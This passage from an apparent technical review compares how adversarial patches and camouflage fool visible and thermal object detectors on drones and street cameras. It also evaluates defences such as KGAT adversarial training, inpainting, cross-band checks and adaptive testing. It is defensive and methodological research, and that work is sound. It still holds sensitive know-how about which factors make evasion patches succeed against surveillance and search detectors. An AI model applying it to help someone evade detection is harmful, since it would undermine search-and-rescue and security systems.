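Attacks on drones should also succeed less often as distance increases, because the decline follows from resolution and appears in several trials. Success should still depend on the detector and the surroundings, though the rates will change. Equalisation and calibration faults arise before the image reaches any detector, so they could affect drones at any height if the camera and its settings are vulnerable.

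The high success rates should not carry over to people seen from 60 m or more. A car seen from 100 m, however, covers about as many XT2 pixels as a pedestrian 17 m from the street camera, so a large pattern on it could still be visible. But 17 m is beyond the range in which these trials measured success.

None of the four teams reports a success rate for a person filmed from a drone, or tests its pattern against a detector trained on aerial thermal images. An evaluator could do both in one trial by filming volunteers from several heights, starting at about 10 m. Each volunteer would wear, in turn, the optimised pattern, a shuffled version of it and a plain garment with the same average brightness. The pattern stops mattering at the height where the detector misses all three equally often. Above that height, any remaining misses would be due to low contrast or small size, which the evaluator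 could measure without an adversarial pattern.

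## How attack success differs between infrared and visible light

Most flights and ground trials tested only one band or pooled the results from both, so they can't show whether a thermal detector is easier to fool than a colour one. Studies that test the same pattern in both bands and report each separately give better evidence. In simulated tests on aerial images, patterns optimised for both bands were slightly to clearly more effective in infrared than in visible light, but patterns made without a model of heat were much less effective in infrared.

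### Separate rates for the same patch

The table gives the percentage attack success rate (ASR) in each band for two attacks on vehicles. Long and colleagues measured the CDUPatch rates on MSDrone. Huang and colleagues tested MEC-Patch with and without its library of emissivities.

| Attack and detector | Visible | Infrared | Infrared minus visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDUPatch, YOLOv5 | 69.2 | 73.8 | +4.6 |
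| CDUPatch, YOLOv8 | 63.0 | 67.4 | +4.4 |
| CDUPatch without its colour-to-heat map, YOLOv5 | 41.3 | 20.7 | −20.6 |
| CDUPatch without its colour-to-heat map, YOLOv8 | 38.5 | 23.3 | −15.2 |
| MEC-Patch, YOLOv5 | 64.2 | 76.8 | +12.6 |
| MEC-Patch, YOLOv11 | 61.0 | 78.4 | +17.4 |
| MEC-Patch without emissivities, YOLOv5 | 36.3 | 17.4 | −18.9 |
| MEC-Patch without emissivities, YOLOv11 | 33.6 | 15.8 | −17.8 |

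The text of the MEC-Patch paper gives 64.2% and 76.8% as the rates for two different detectors, but its table lists them as the visible and infrared rates for YOLOv5. The table is probably right, because Huang and colleagues later describe other figures from the table's infrared column as infrared rates.

These rates are also hard to reconcile with the paper's overall results, which range from 69.0% to 73.7% for YOLOv11 on three datasets. If the overall rate counted cars missed in both bands, it could not exceed 61.0%, and if it counted cars missed in at least one band, it could not be lower than 78.4%. The overall rates may be averages of some kind, or the separate rates may come from different images.

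CDUPatch's pattern may not account for all of its higher success rate in infrared. Long and colleagues also tested plain panels in five colours, all of which hid more vehicles in infrared than in visible light. The averages were 7.3% and 3.9%, a gap of 3.4 points, compared with 4.6 points for the optimised patch against YOLOv5. If the plain panels were tested on the same detector and images, which is unclear from the paper, optimisation added about 65 points in visible light and 66 or 67 in infrared. Sampling error could also explain the optimised patch's gap, since with 500 vehicles in each band, 4.6 points would be within the usual 95% margin for two independent samples.

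Neither explanation can account for the size of MEC-Patch's lead. But the formula used for its infrared patches counts only emitted radiation, which overstates their contrast. This error affects only the infrared results.

### Patterns made without a model of heat

Without a model of heat, the infrared success rates lost 65% to 80% of their original value. Against YOLOv5, CDUPatch's rate fell to 20.7%, only about 5 points above the rate for random patches on MSDrone (15.6%, probably averaged over both bands). Most of the remaining success may therefore have come from covering part of the car. *Thermal Topology Collapse* gives a reason to expect this drop: attacks designed for visible light rely on colour contrast and fine texture, which hot or cold materials can't directly reproduce.

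The visible rates also fell, by 39% to 45% of their value. This is surprising because an optimiser that no longer has to fool an infrared camera should have more freedom to fool the visible one. The reduced versions may be weaker attacks in general, in which case the model of heat matters less than the table suggests. For MEC-Patch, Huang and colleagues say the reduced version fits infrared brightness directly, but they don't explain why choosing brightness freely did so badly in a digital test.

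Two changes besides leaving out the model of heat made the attack succeed more often in visible light than in infrared. When Huang and colleagues kept the emissivities but stopped optimising the patch's position, the success rates against YOLOv5 were 32.4% in visible light and 18.5% in infrared. With a fixed rectangular shape, they were 45.8% and 42.1%. The order was the same against YOLOv11 in both tests, so only the complete attack succeeded more often in infrared.

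One possible reason is that a thermal detector has fewer cues to use. A patch that covers the right part of a car could remove much of the evidence, while one in the wrong place leaves the outline and the warm parts intact. If so, infrared attacks would be stronger than visible-light attacks when the patch is well placed, but would lose more of their effect when it is misplaced.

### How the optimiser affects the gap

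*Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UNIPatch, the earlier two-band attack that later studies use as a baseline. The attack relies on the patch's outline, which both visible and infrared cameras can record. The team tested it digitally on pedestrians in 120 image pairs from LLVIP, chosen because the detector had perfect average precision on them without the attack. The table gives the fall in average precision, in percentage points.

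| Detector | Visible | Infrared |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 94.3 | 88.3 |
| YOLOv5 | 82.1 | 87.2 |
| YOLOv7 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.4 | 83.9 |
| EfficientDet | 76.5 | 84.8 |
| RetinaNet | 82.1 | 71.1 |
| Mean | 85.7 | 84.8 |

Three detectors lost more in visible light and three in infrared, and the mean losses differ by less than one point. The attack's search may have contributed to this balance, because it scores each shape on the band where that shape performs worse. The gap between bands depended more on what else the search could change. YOLOv3 lost 99.2 points in visible light and 74.3 in infrared when the patches' position was fixed. Letting the search change their position as well as their shape reduced the gap from 25 points to 6.

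Unoptimised control shapes, such as circles and squares of the same size and in the same places, lowered average precision on pedestrians by 24.9 points in visible light and 14.0 in infrared. (The published averages are lower because they divide the sum of five results by six.) Plain panels on cars, by contrast, had a larger effect in infrared, so a comparison between bands needs a separate control in each.

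Zhu, Zeng and colleagues simulated clothing designed to hide people in both visible and infrared images, and found that the difference in success between the two bands depended on the optimisation method. They used the same detectors and test images throughout. With one standard method, the clothing hid people from YOLOv11 in 34.0% of visible images and 22.6% of infrared ones. A second gave 92.4% and 86.8%, and the team's own method gave 98.8% and 99.4%. Testing only the first method would have made the thermal detector seem much harder to fool.

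### People filmed by both cameras at once

The trial of the real clothing comes closest to a fair comparison. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues filmed five volunteers at ground level with a phone and a FLIR thermal camera simultaneously. They filmed from every direction at distances of 2 to 15 m and sampled 5,220 image pairs. For the separate-band test, they ran one YOLOv11 detector on the visible images and another on the thermal ones. The table gives the percentage of people each detector missed at a confidence threshold of 0.6.

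| What the volunteers wore or held | Visible | Infrared |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 9.4 | 11.6 |
| Clothes with a random pattern | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| UNIPatch | 21.0 | 22.2 |
| Optimised clothes | 61.2 | 64.4 |

The optimised clothes had a 3.2-point higher attack success rate in infrared than in visible light, but the thermal detector also missed more people in ordinary clothes. The optimised clothes raised attack success over ordinary clothes by 51.8 points in visible light and 52.8 in infrared, and over the random pattern by 52.4 and 54.7 points. With only five volunteers, such small differences between infrared and visible light could easily be due to chance.

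The visible and thermal patterns share the clothing's surface, so the near-equal success rates may reflect how the optimiser divided that surface between them. Clothing made for only one band might do better in that band and could reveal a difference between the bands that doesn't appear when the patterns share a surface.

The recordings run from morning to nightfall, but the published rates pool all times of day. A visible-light detector might miss more people as the light fades, with or without the pattern, so the pooled rates can't be used to compare attack success in infrared and visible light for daytime or night-time alone.

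### Why rates from different papers can't be ranked

The UNIPatch results show how much published rates for a single attack can vary. The last row is from tests with simulated people on street images, and the others are from tests on LLVIP.

| Study | Detector | What counts as a success | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei, Huang and colleagues | YOLOv3 | Person missed in both bands | 83.3% |
| Long and colleagues | YOLOv3 | Fall in the number of detections | 52.0% |
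| Long and colleagues | YOLOv8 | Fall in the number of detections | 40.3% |
| Zhu, Ming and colleagues | YOLOv8 | No detection at the object's position | 23.6% |
| Zhu, Zeng and colleagues | YOLOv11 | Person missed in the band tested | 2.8% visible, 4.4% infrared |

The definition alone can't explain the first result, since requiring a miss in both bands should lower the success rate. Wei, Huang and colleagues optimised a new shape for every image pair, which gave their attack an advantage over a patch reused across images. Zhu, Ming and colleagues optimised their attack on another detector, COMO. They also measured an ASR of only 18.1% for CDUPatch against YOLOv8 on LLVIP, compared with the 63.0% that Long and colleagues had reported.

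Success rates for real patches show a similar spread. Wei, Huang and colleagues reported 73.5% for a person standing 4 m away and facing the cameras. The rates of 21.0% and 22.2% in the later ground trial cover all directions and longer distances, and are only about 11 points above the miss rates for ordinary clothes.

Attack success can depend far more on the detector than on the band. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues optimised clothing to hide people from an early-fusion detector. In simulation, it hid them from that detector in every case, but from YOLOv11 in only 1.0% of cases.

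Attack success also depends on the type of object. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested a patch attack on models that interpret infrared images and reported attack success rates of 98.67% for dogs, 94.33% for people, 61.00% for cars and 56.00% for bicycles. The study suggests that a patch of fixed size covers less of the visual evidence the model uses when the object is longer or more spread out. A gap of more than 30 points between one paper's rate for people in infrared and another's rate for cars in visible light could therefore have nothing to do with the band.

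### One set of detections, several rates

Suppose 100 cars appear in a set of paired images. Without a patch, the visible detector finds 80 of them and the infrared detector finds 90. With the patch, the detectors miss some of these cars and still draw a box around others but label them as trucks. Cars that a detector missed without the patch remain undetected.

| | Visible | Infrared |
|---|---|---|
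| Found without the patch | 80 | 90 |
| With the patch, still labelled as a car | 32 | 27 |
| With the patch, labelled as a truck | 8 | 27 |
| With the patch, no box | 40 | 36 |
| **ASR counting lost boxes** | **50%** | **40%** |
| **ASR counting lost or wrongly labelled cars** | **60%** | **70%** |
| **Share of all 100 cars without a box** | **60%** | **46%** |

The attack does better in visible light under the first definition, which follows Long and colleagues, but better in infrared under the second, which is close to the one Huang and colleagues use. The third definition is the miss rate that Zhu, Zeng and colleagues report as their ASR, and it includes cars the detector would have missed without the attack. AirflowAttack's ASR counts changes in the scene label, so it has no equivalent in this table.

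The right count depends on the task. An operator who watches for any vehicle would still see the wrongly labelled cars, but software that raises an alarm only for cars would ignore them. An evaluator can avoid the problem by publishing the counts in the first four rows, so that readers can calculate any of the rates.

Using the same confidence threshold in both bands can still make the comparison unfair. Suppose an infrared detector typically gives a car a score of 0.9 and a visible-light detector gives it 0.7, and a patch lowers both scores by 40%, to 0.54 and 0.42. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses the car only in visible light, even though the patch had the same relative effect in both bands. For CDUPatch against YOLOv5, changing only the threshold changed the attack success rate by more than twice the gap between the bands.

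### A comparison that would settle the question

A fair test would use a drone that records visible and thermal video at the same time, so that the visible and thermal detectors are tested on the same cars and the same passes. The two detectors should have the same architecture and training procedure and be trained on the same image pairs. The evaluator should train each detector several times, since results could vary by a few points between runs by chance. Each detector's threshold should allow the same number of false alarms per clean image.

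Comparing attack success between the bands would require three patches of equal area, one optimised for visible light, one for infrared and one for both. Each should receive the same amount of optimisation and be tested in both bands. The single-band patches would show how vulnerable each detector is when the attacker targets only its band, and the third would show how much effectiveness the attacker loses by targeting both. Each band also needs its own plain and shuffled controls.

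A drone's colour camera usually has many more pixels than its thermal camera, so a visible pattern should survive at heights where a thermal one has blurred away. Attack success therefore needs to be compared twice. Comparing it on the original footage would measure the difference an operator faces. Repeating the comparison with the visible images shrunk until a car covers the same number of pixels in both bands would show how much of that difference remains at equal resolution.

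Day and night flights should be reported separately, because the attack success rate (ASR) can mislead when one detector hardly works. Suppose that at night the visible detector finds 10 of 100 cars without a patch and 4 with it, while the infrared detector finds 90 without it and 45 with it. The ASR is 60% in visible light and 50% in infrared, but the patch hid only 6 cars from the visible detector and 45 from the infrared one. If the visible detector finds no targets even without a patch, as happened in *AegisBench*'s low-light tests on people, its ASR cannot be calculated.

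The number of cars limits how small a difference the test can detect. If the patch hides 30% of the cars in exactly one of the two bands, a paired test would need more than 900 independent cars for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, and about 100 for a 15-point difference. Extra frames of the same car would not count as additional cars.

A few searches in October 2026 found no aerial study that meets these conditions, though they may have missed one. An evaluator could run a digital version on DroneVehicle's day and night test pairs, using each image's own bounding boxes to place the patch. This could show which detector is more sensitive to pasted patterns, but flight tests would be needed to check whether the difference holds for real panels.

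## Experiments on defences

Most of the detectors in the attack studies had no protection against adversarial patterns. An agency can retrain its detector to resist them, try to remove them from the image, or check the detector's output against other evidence.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training teaches a detector with attacked images. It looks for the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

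Here x is a training image, y its correct boxes and labels, L the detector's loss and E the average over the training set. The inner maximum is the largest loss an attacker can cause without changing any pixel by more than ε. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to make that loss small. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so for each batch of images the training program approximates it with a few steps of PGD, then updates the weights.

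Training with ten PGD steps takes eleven gradient calculations per weight update instead of one. When Zhao and colleagues trained YOLOv8 this way, each pass through M3FD's training images took 307 seconds, or about 8.5 hours for all 100 passes. They give no time for standard training, so the added training time is unknown. The trained detector still runs at its usual speed on a drone.

The loss of clean accuracy matters more to a search team, and it may be partly due to low contrast in thermal images. If a person is 16 grey levels brighter than the ground, which is about 1.25 °C in a frame that spans 20 °C, an attack with a bound of 8 can remove all the contrast by darkening the person by 8 levels and brightening the ground by 8. Training then penalises the detector for missing someone who is no longer visible in the image, which may make it less reliable on faint people in clean images too.

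### How heat enters the loss

Knowledge-guided adversarial training (KGAT), which Zhao and colleagues published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in May 2026, adds information about which classes look warmer. For each training image, software averages the grey values inside the labelled boxes of each class and ranks the classes by brightness. It then does the same with the boxes the detector predicts and compares the two orders:

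ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( K(K² − 1) )

K is the number of classes in the image and d is the difference between a class's two ranks. Identical orders give ρ = 1 and opposite orders give −1. Ranks change in jumps, so ρ has no useful gradient to train on. KGAT instead uses it to set how much each image counts:

KGAT loss = average of w₁ · w₂ · L, with w₁ = 1 − ln(1 + 0.5ρ) and w₂ = (0.95 + 0.1S)^1.1

Suppose the average grey level in an image is 160 for people, 130 for cars and 100 for motorcycles. If the predicted boxes for people shift onto the road and their average drops to 120, people and cars swap places in the order of grey levels. Then ρ falls from 1 to 0.5 and w₁ rises from 0.59 to 0.78, so the image counts about 30% more.

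S measures how stable the brightness order of the classes is across the dataset. If cars are brighter than people in 90 of 100 images and darker in 10, that pair's stability is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. S averages this over the pairs of classes in the image. S has little effect because w₂ only ranges from about 0.95 to 1.06.

KGAT uses both weights only during training. The finished detector does not check whether a car is warmer than a person, so it does not warn the operator when the temperature order looks wrong.

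### Clean, attacked and corrupted images

The table gives YOLOv8's mAP, in percent, on the three datasets. "Adversarial" is an established method that trains on the classification or localisation attack, whichever does more damage. The attack in the table alternates between the two.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | Attack | Blur | Salt noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3FD | Standard | 81.6 | 11.8 | 57.3 | 62.8 | 51.7 |
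| M3FD | Adversarial | 65.8 | 55.9 | 41.0 | 51.7 | 46.8 |
| M3FD | Adversarial + KGAT | 72.2 | 68.8 | 47.4 | 60.2 | 55.9 |
| FLIR-ADAS | Standard | 68.7 | 7.9 | 46.6 | 49.9 | 45.6 |
| FLIR-ADAS | Adversarial | 45.1 | 38.2 | 35.6 | 37.6 | 31.5 |
| FLIR-ADAS | Adversarial + KGAT | 59.1 | 49.2 | 41.5 | 51.5 | 47.2 |
| KAIST | Standard | 74.9 | 7.2 | 49.6 | 54.1 | 50.4 |
| KAIST | Adversarial | 51.5 | 41.7 | 38.6 | 40.4 | 34.4 |
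| KAIST | Adversarial + KGAT | 61.0 | 52.3 | 44.3 | 56.3 | 48.4 |

Ordinary adversarial training lowered YOLOv8's scores on clean images by 16 to 24 points. KGAT recovered 6 to 14 of those points and also raised every score under attack.

On all three datasets, both adversarially trained detectors did worse on blurred images than the undefended detector. This matters for drones because their motion blurs images on every flight, while an attack on the video stream may never happen. An agency that adopted the M3FD version of KGAT in the table would lose 9.4 points on clean images and 9.9 on blurred ones.

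Zhao and colleagues also combined KGAT with SALC, which pairs adversarial training with changes to the network's design. They tested the combination on all six detectors, including EFLNet and InfMAE, which were built for infrared. Each cell gives mAP on clean M3FD images, then mAP under the alternating attack.

| Detector | Standard | SALC | SALC + KGAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 71.3 / 8.9 | 66.4 / 36.3 | 68.5 / 37.1 |
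| Faster R-CNN | 78.3 / 13.8 | 67.6 / 56.7 | 72.4 / 61.9 |
| YOLOv8 | 81.6 / 11.8 | 71.2 / 61.3 | 73.9 / 69.9 |
| DINO | 86.9 / 15.3 | 74.4 / 63.7 | 81.6 / 69.8 |
| EFLNet | 88.1 / 6.4 | 80.2 / 63.6 | 82.6 / 66.1 |
| InfMAE | 84.7 / 12.7 | 76.3 / 67.1 | 80.4 / 68.9 |

KGAT's gain over SALC under attack ranged from 0.8 points on SSD to 8.6 on YOLOv8. With KGAT alone, all six detectors still scored lower on clean images than with standard training. Only SSD avoided that loss, and only when the team combined KGAT with RobustDet, another design change. KGAT adds 3 to 4% to adversarial training time, so teams that already use adversarial training have little reason not to try it.

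It is less clear that heat explains the gain. KGAT gives more weight to images whose predicted boxes have shifted, so it may work partly by concentrating on difficult images. However, it beat CWAT, which reweights the loss by class, by 6.6 points under the alternating attack on YOLOv8. A closer control would weight each image by the error in its boxes and ignore brightness.

### Were the attacks strong enough?

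The first table casts doubt on the scores under attack. Random noise lowered the KGAT detector's score on M3FD to 55.9%, while the optimised attack lowered it only to 68.8%. An attack that finds the worst change within its limit should do more harm than random noise of similar size. The noise will have changed about 18% of pixels by more than the attack's limit of 8 grey levels, but that hardly explains a gap of 13 points.

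A likely explanation is that training left the detector's gradients uninformative. The loss can become nearly flat around each image, leaving PGD no direction to follow even though harmful changes exist a little further away. More steps don't necessarily help, since another attack, DAG, ran for 150 steps and still left the detector at 67.1%. The true worst case is probably below 56%. An evaluator could look for it with perturbations computed on another detector, or with a search that uses only confidence scores.

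### Patches, aerial views and night

Zhao and colleagues tested one patch attack, the insulation-based AIP, in a simulation on pedestrians from FLIR-ADAS. They used only people whom the detector had found with high confidence before the attack. Adding KGAT to YOLOv8 trained with SALC lowered the attack success rate from 71.4% to 65.6%, a small improvement that still left about two-thirds of the people undetected. The training had prepared the detector for changes of at most 8 grey levels per pixel, whereas a cold patch can change a pixel by 100.

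None of the three datasets is aerial, and KAIST contains almost only pedestrians. KGAT has less to learn from when there are few classes to rank, and the team reports a smaller average gain on KAIST for DINO. Drone images would often have the same problem. With only two classes in view, ρ is either 1 or −1, so an image's weight is either about 0.6 or about 1.7.

Small objects also make the brightness averages less reliable, because a one-pixel labelling error is 17% of the width of a person 6 pixels across. When the team randomly shifted and resized the training boxes by up to 30%, the score of SALC with KGAT under attack fell from 69.9% to 59.3%.

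The brightness comparison described earlier covers clear days, overcast days and dusk, but the results don't separate day from night. From above, the brightness order of cars and people could easily reverse between the two. A car's dark roof in strong sun is hotter than a person, but on a clear night it can cool below the air temperature. If each order held in half the images, the pair's stability would be zero. The detector wouldn't learn a false rule, because ρ compares the predictions with the order in the same image, but the pair would count as useless under S. HIT-UAV's file names record day and night, so an evaluator could calculate each pair's stability separately for day and night before training anything.

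### Finding and repairing patches

A more direct defence is to train the detector on patches. *Thermal Topology Collapse* tested this by retraining YOLOv3 on images with UPPA's cold patches, mixed with clean images at a ratio of 5 to 1. On MFNet, another street-level dataset, UPPA's attack success rate fell from 86.21% to 28.16%. Re-optimising the patch against the retrained detector raised the rate to 36.89%.

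The team does not report the retrained detector's accuracy on images without a patch. If the detector had stopped finding faint or distant people, the patch would have had fewer difficult cases left to hide, and the attack's success rate would have fallen even if the detector were no more resistant to it. The retraining also used only one family of cold patches, so warm patches or different shapes would need a separate test.

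Another approach is to repair the image rather than change the detector. Software finds the suspicious area, erases it and fills it in from its surroundings (inpainting). *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* showed that a network could find older colour patches almost perfectly. Zhao and colleagues describe DIFFender, which locates and restores adversarial areas in infrared images with a diffusion model, a network that generates plausible image content. They also mention POD, which instead adds random patches to the training images.

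Inpainting lowered UPPA's success rate only from 86.21% to 66.09%. The researchers used a "non-blind" version, which normally means the software is given the patch's location. If so, a deployed system would probably do worse, because it would have to find the patch itself. The researchers attribute the weak result to the patches' smooth shapes, which have no fine detail for a filter to remove, and to heat information that the repair can't restore. A cold area on a coat could also be thick cloth.

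Inpainting itself may cause part of the 66.09%. If it replaces a warm torso with something cooler, the detector could miss the person even after the patch is removed. Erasing and inpainting the same area on people without patches would serve as a control.

Inpainting, which fills in suspicious areas of an image, could erase most of a person seen from 100 m, who covers only 30 to 70 pixels. It should suit car roofs better, because a 1.2 m panel usually has plain roof on all sides, but this prediction is based on geometry and would need a test on DroneVehicle. Inpainting also takes computing time on every frame in which the software suspects a patch, and a sunroof or roof box could trigger it by mistake.

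### Agreement between visible and thermal images

A drone with visible-light and infrared cameras can compare what each camera's detector finds. If only one detector finds a car, the system can alert the operator. This would catch a pattern that works in only one band. It could also catch CamoShift's displaced cars if the check compares positions.

An attack on both visible light and infrared is harder to detect by comparing the two bands. Huang and colleagues argue that attacks on one band have difficulty evading such a check, but they did not test one. Their simulated patch hid 61.0% of cars from YOLOv11 in visible light and 78.4% in infrared. If both rates refer to the same cars, the patch hid between 39% and 61% of them in both bands, and the check would miss these. It would flag the cars hidden in only one band, which make up between 17% and 61% of the total.

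Flagging disagreements between the visible-light and infrared detectors would cause many false alarms, because both make ordinary errors. In the ground trial by Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, the detectors missed 9.4% of people in ordinary clothes in visible light and 11.6% in infrared. If those misses were independent, the detectors would disagree on about 19% of people without any attack. The check also roughly doubles the computing load if the drone normally runs one detector.

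A visible-light detector may fail to find people after dark. Aaryan and Zhou, whose survey concerns cars, therefore recommend weighting each sensor by its reliability in the current conditions. They note that when the visible-light detector doesn't confirm a thermal detection at night, this is not itself evidence of an attack. They did not test the recommendation, and they caution that a convincing heat source can still get past this defence. On a search flight, a thermal detection should never need confirmation from the colour camera before it reaches the operator.

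### Consistency over frames and viewpoints

Aaryan and Zhou also propose checking whether detections stay consistent over time. On a drone, the software could raise an alert when a tracked object vanishes in the middle of the frame, since cars and people normally leave at the edge or pass behind something. This would catch a patch that starts to work partway through the drone's approach.

The tracker needs little computation because it uses boxes the detector has already produced. The number of false alarms depends on how long the software waits before alerting. YOLOv4 missed about 9% of the objects in HIT-UAV's test images, which contain between eight and nine objects on average. At seven frames a second, an alert for every missed object would sound about five times a second. Waiting for a second without a detection would remove most of these alerts, but not those for objects that the detector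 misses repeatedly for reasons other than an attack.

If the detector never finds the car, the tracker never starts a track that could later be lost. Flying around the car may not help either, because Long and colleagues report that their patches worked from every direction. But they found a limit on tilt, so changing the camera's angle above the horizon should reveal more than circling at the same height.

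### A second pass

There is better evidence that patches work less well from greater heights. In the colour-camera flights with the DJI Mini 2, patches hid 73% of objects from YOLOv3 at 45 to 60 m but only 12% at 105 to 120 m. If the same cars had appeared at both heights, no more than 12% could have gone undetected on both passes. The flights were not designed to test a defence, so adding a second, higher pass is still a proposal. It would also require the detector to find unpatched cars about as well from the greater height.

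For people, a lower second pass makes more sense. Descending from 100 to 60 m increases a person's width in the image from 7 pixels to 12, while most clothing patterns remain too fine to resolve. The lower pass would also catch people the detector had missed only because they appeared small.

Flying lower takes longer. At 5 m/s, with no overlap between strips, a drone with the XT2's 25 mm lens covers a square kilometre in about 76 minutes from 100 m and about 128 minutes from 60 m, not counting turns. Few teams would have time to repeat a whole search at the lower height, but they could revisit places where another check had raised an alert. In surveillance, it could be worth waiting to make a pass after sunset, because a pattern of colours should then lose its heat contrast.

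### Limits on raw temperature

If a camera saves raw values, software could run a simple plausibility check and flag anything on a vehicle that appears far colder than the air. In the earlier calculation, a low-emissivity surface on a car at 27 °C appeared to be at −6 °C under a cold sky. The software could also record the highest and lowest raw values in each frame and warn the operator when a hot source has reduced the contrast of everything else.

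The test follows from physics, and its success rate on real patches is unknown. It would miss a colour pattern warmed by the sun, because the pattern's temperatures resemble those of any dark or light paint. It would also miss most emissivity patterns under low cloud, when the same surface appears only 4 °C colder than its neighbour. Bare metal reflects the sky in the same way, so sheet-metal roofs and trailers would cause false alarms.

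Comparing each pixel with a limit takes almost no computing power. Storage is a bigger burden because uncompressed raw images at seven frames a second fill about 16.5 GB an hour. Fixed temperature limits for each class would be risky, since cars and people change temperature with the weather. A limit that discarded unusually cold "people" could remove a casualty in wet clothes, so the system should never delete a detection because of an implausible temperature, only flag it for a closer look.

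### Human review

Human review would catch many of the objects that adversarial attacks cause a detector to miss, because a person can often still see them. It would help little when thermal contrast is low.

Some patterns are also hard to notice. For *Thermal Topology Collapse*, twenty volunteers rated on a five-point scale how inconspicuous physical patches looked in photographs. UPPA's curved patches averaged 3.60, and three earlier designs averaged between 2.55 and 3.20. The volunteers did not judge whether a person was present, so the ratings don't measure how many people a reviewer would miss.

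Reviewing every image would cancel out the time the detector saves. One image every 2.1 seconds is about 1,700 an hour, which would take more than two hours to check at five seconds each. A random 5% sample would take about seven minutes. If a hidden car appeared in 1% of the images, the sample would have a 57% chance of including at least one of them. Reviewers should see images both with and without boxes, since a successful attack leaves no box to check.

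### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence that stops an old patch may only have made that patch out of date. An attacker who knows about a repair step R can include it in the objective from the first section and look for

the p that minimises E[ D( R( A(x, p, t) ) ) ]

so that the patch still works after the repair. Adaptive testing means running this stronger attack before trusting the defence. UPPA's second optimisation is a small example. It raised the success rate against the retrained detector by 8.7 points, almost a third more than the old patch achieved. The team stopped after one round and did not train the detector again on the new patch.

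The inpainting experiment did not include such a test. UPPA's search needs only confidence scores, so an evaluator could run it through the inpainting software without calculating gradients. Until someone does, 66.09% is best read as a lower estimate of what an informed attacker could achieve.

KGAT has no extra component at run time to work around, so attacking the finished weights is the right kind of adaptive test. However, the comparison with random noise suggests that the attack was too weak. An evaluator should also optimise patches directly against the KGAT detector, using larger patches and several starting points.

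Operational checks can still help when the attacker knows about them, because a single pattern then has to work in both bands, from two heights and within plausible temperatures. In the CamoShift experiments, a similar requirement, that the patch look natural, lowered its success rate by about nine points. No one has measured how much the checks on a drone would lower an attack's success rate.

To test a defence, the evaluator should fix every threshold in advance and give the attacking team the full rules. Aaryan and Zhou recommend counting both the attacks a defence stops and the genuine hazards it causes a system to miss. For a search drone, this means running the same checks on flights over volunteers with no adversarial pattern, and recording how many volunteers the system overlooks and how long each false alarm delays the search.
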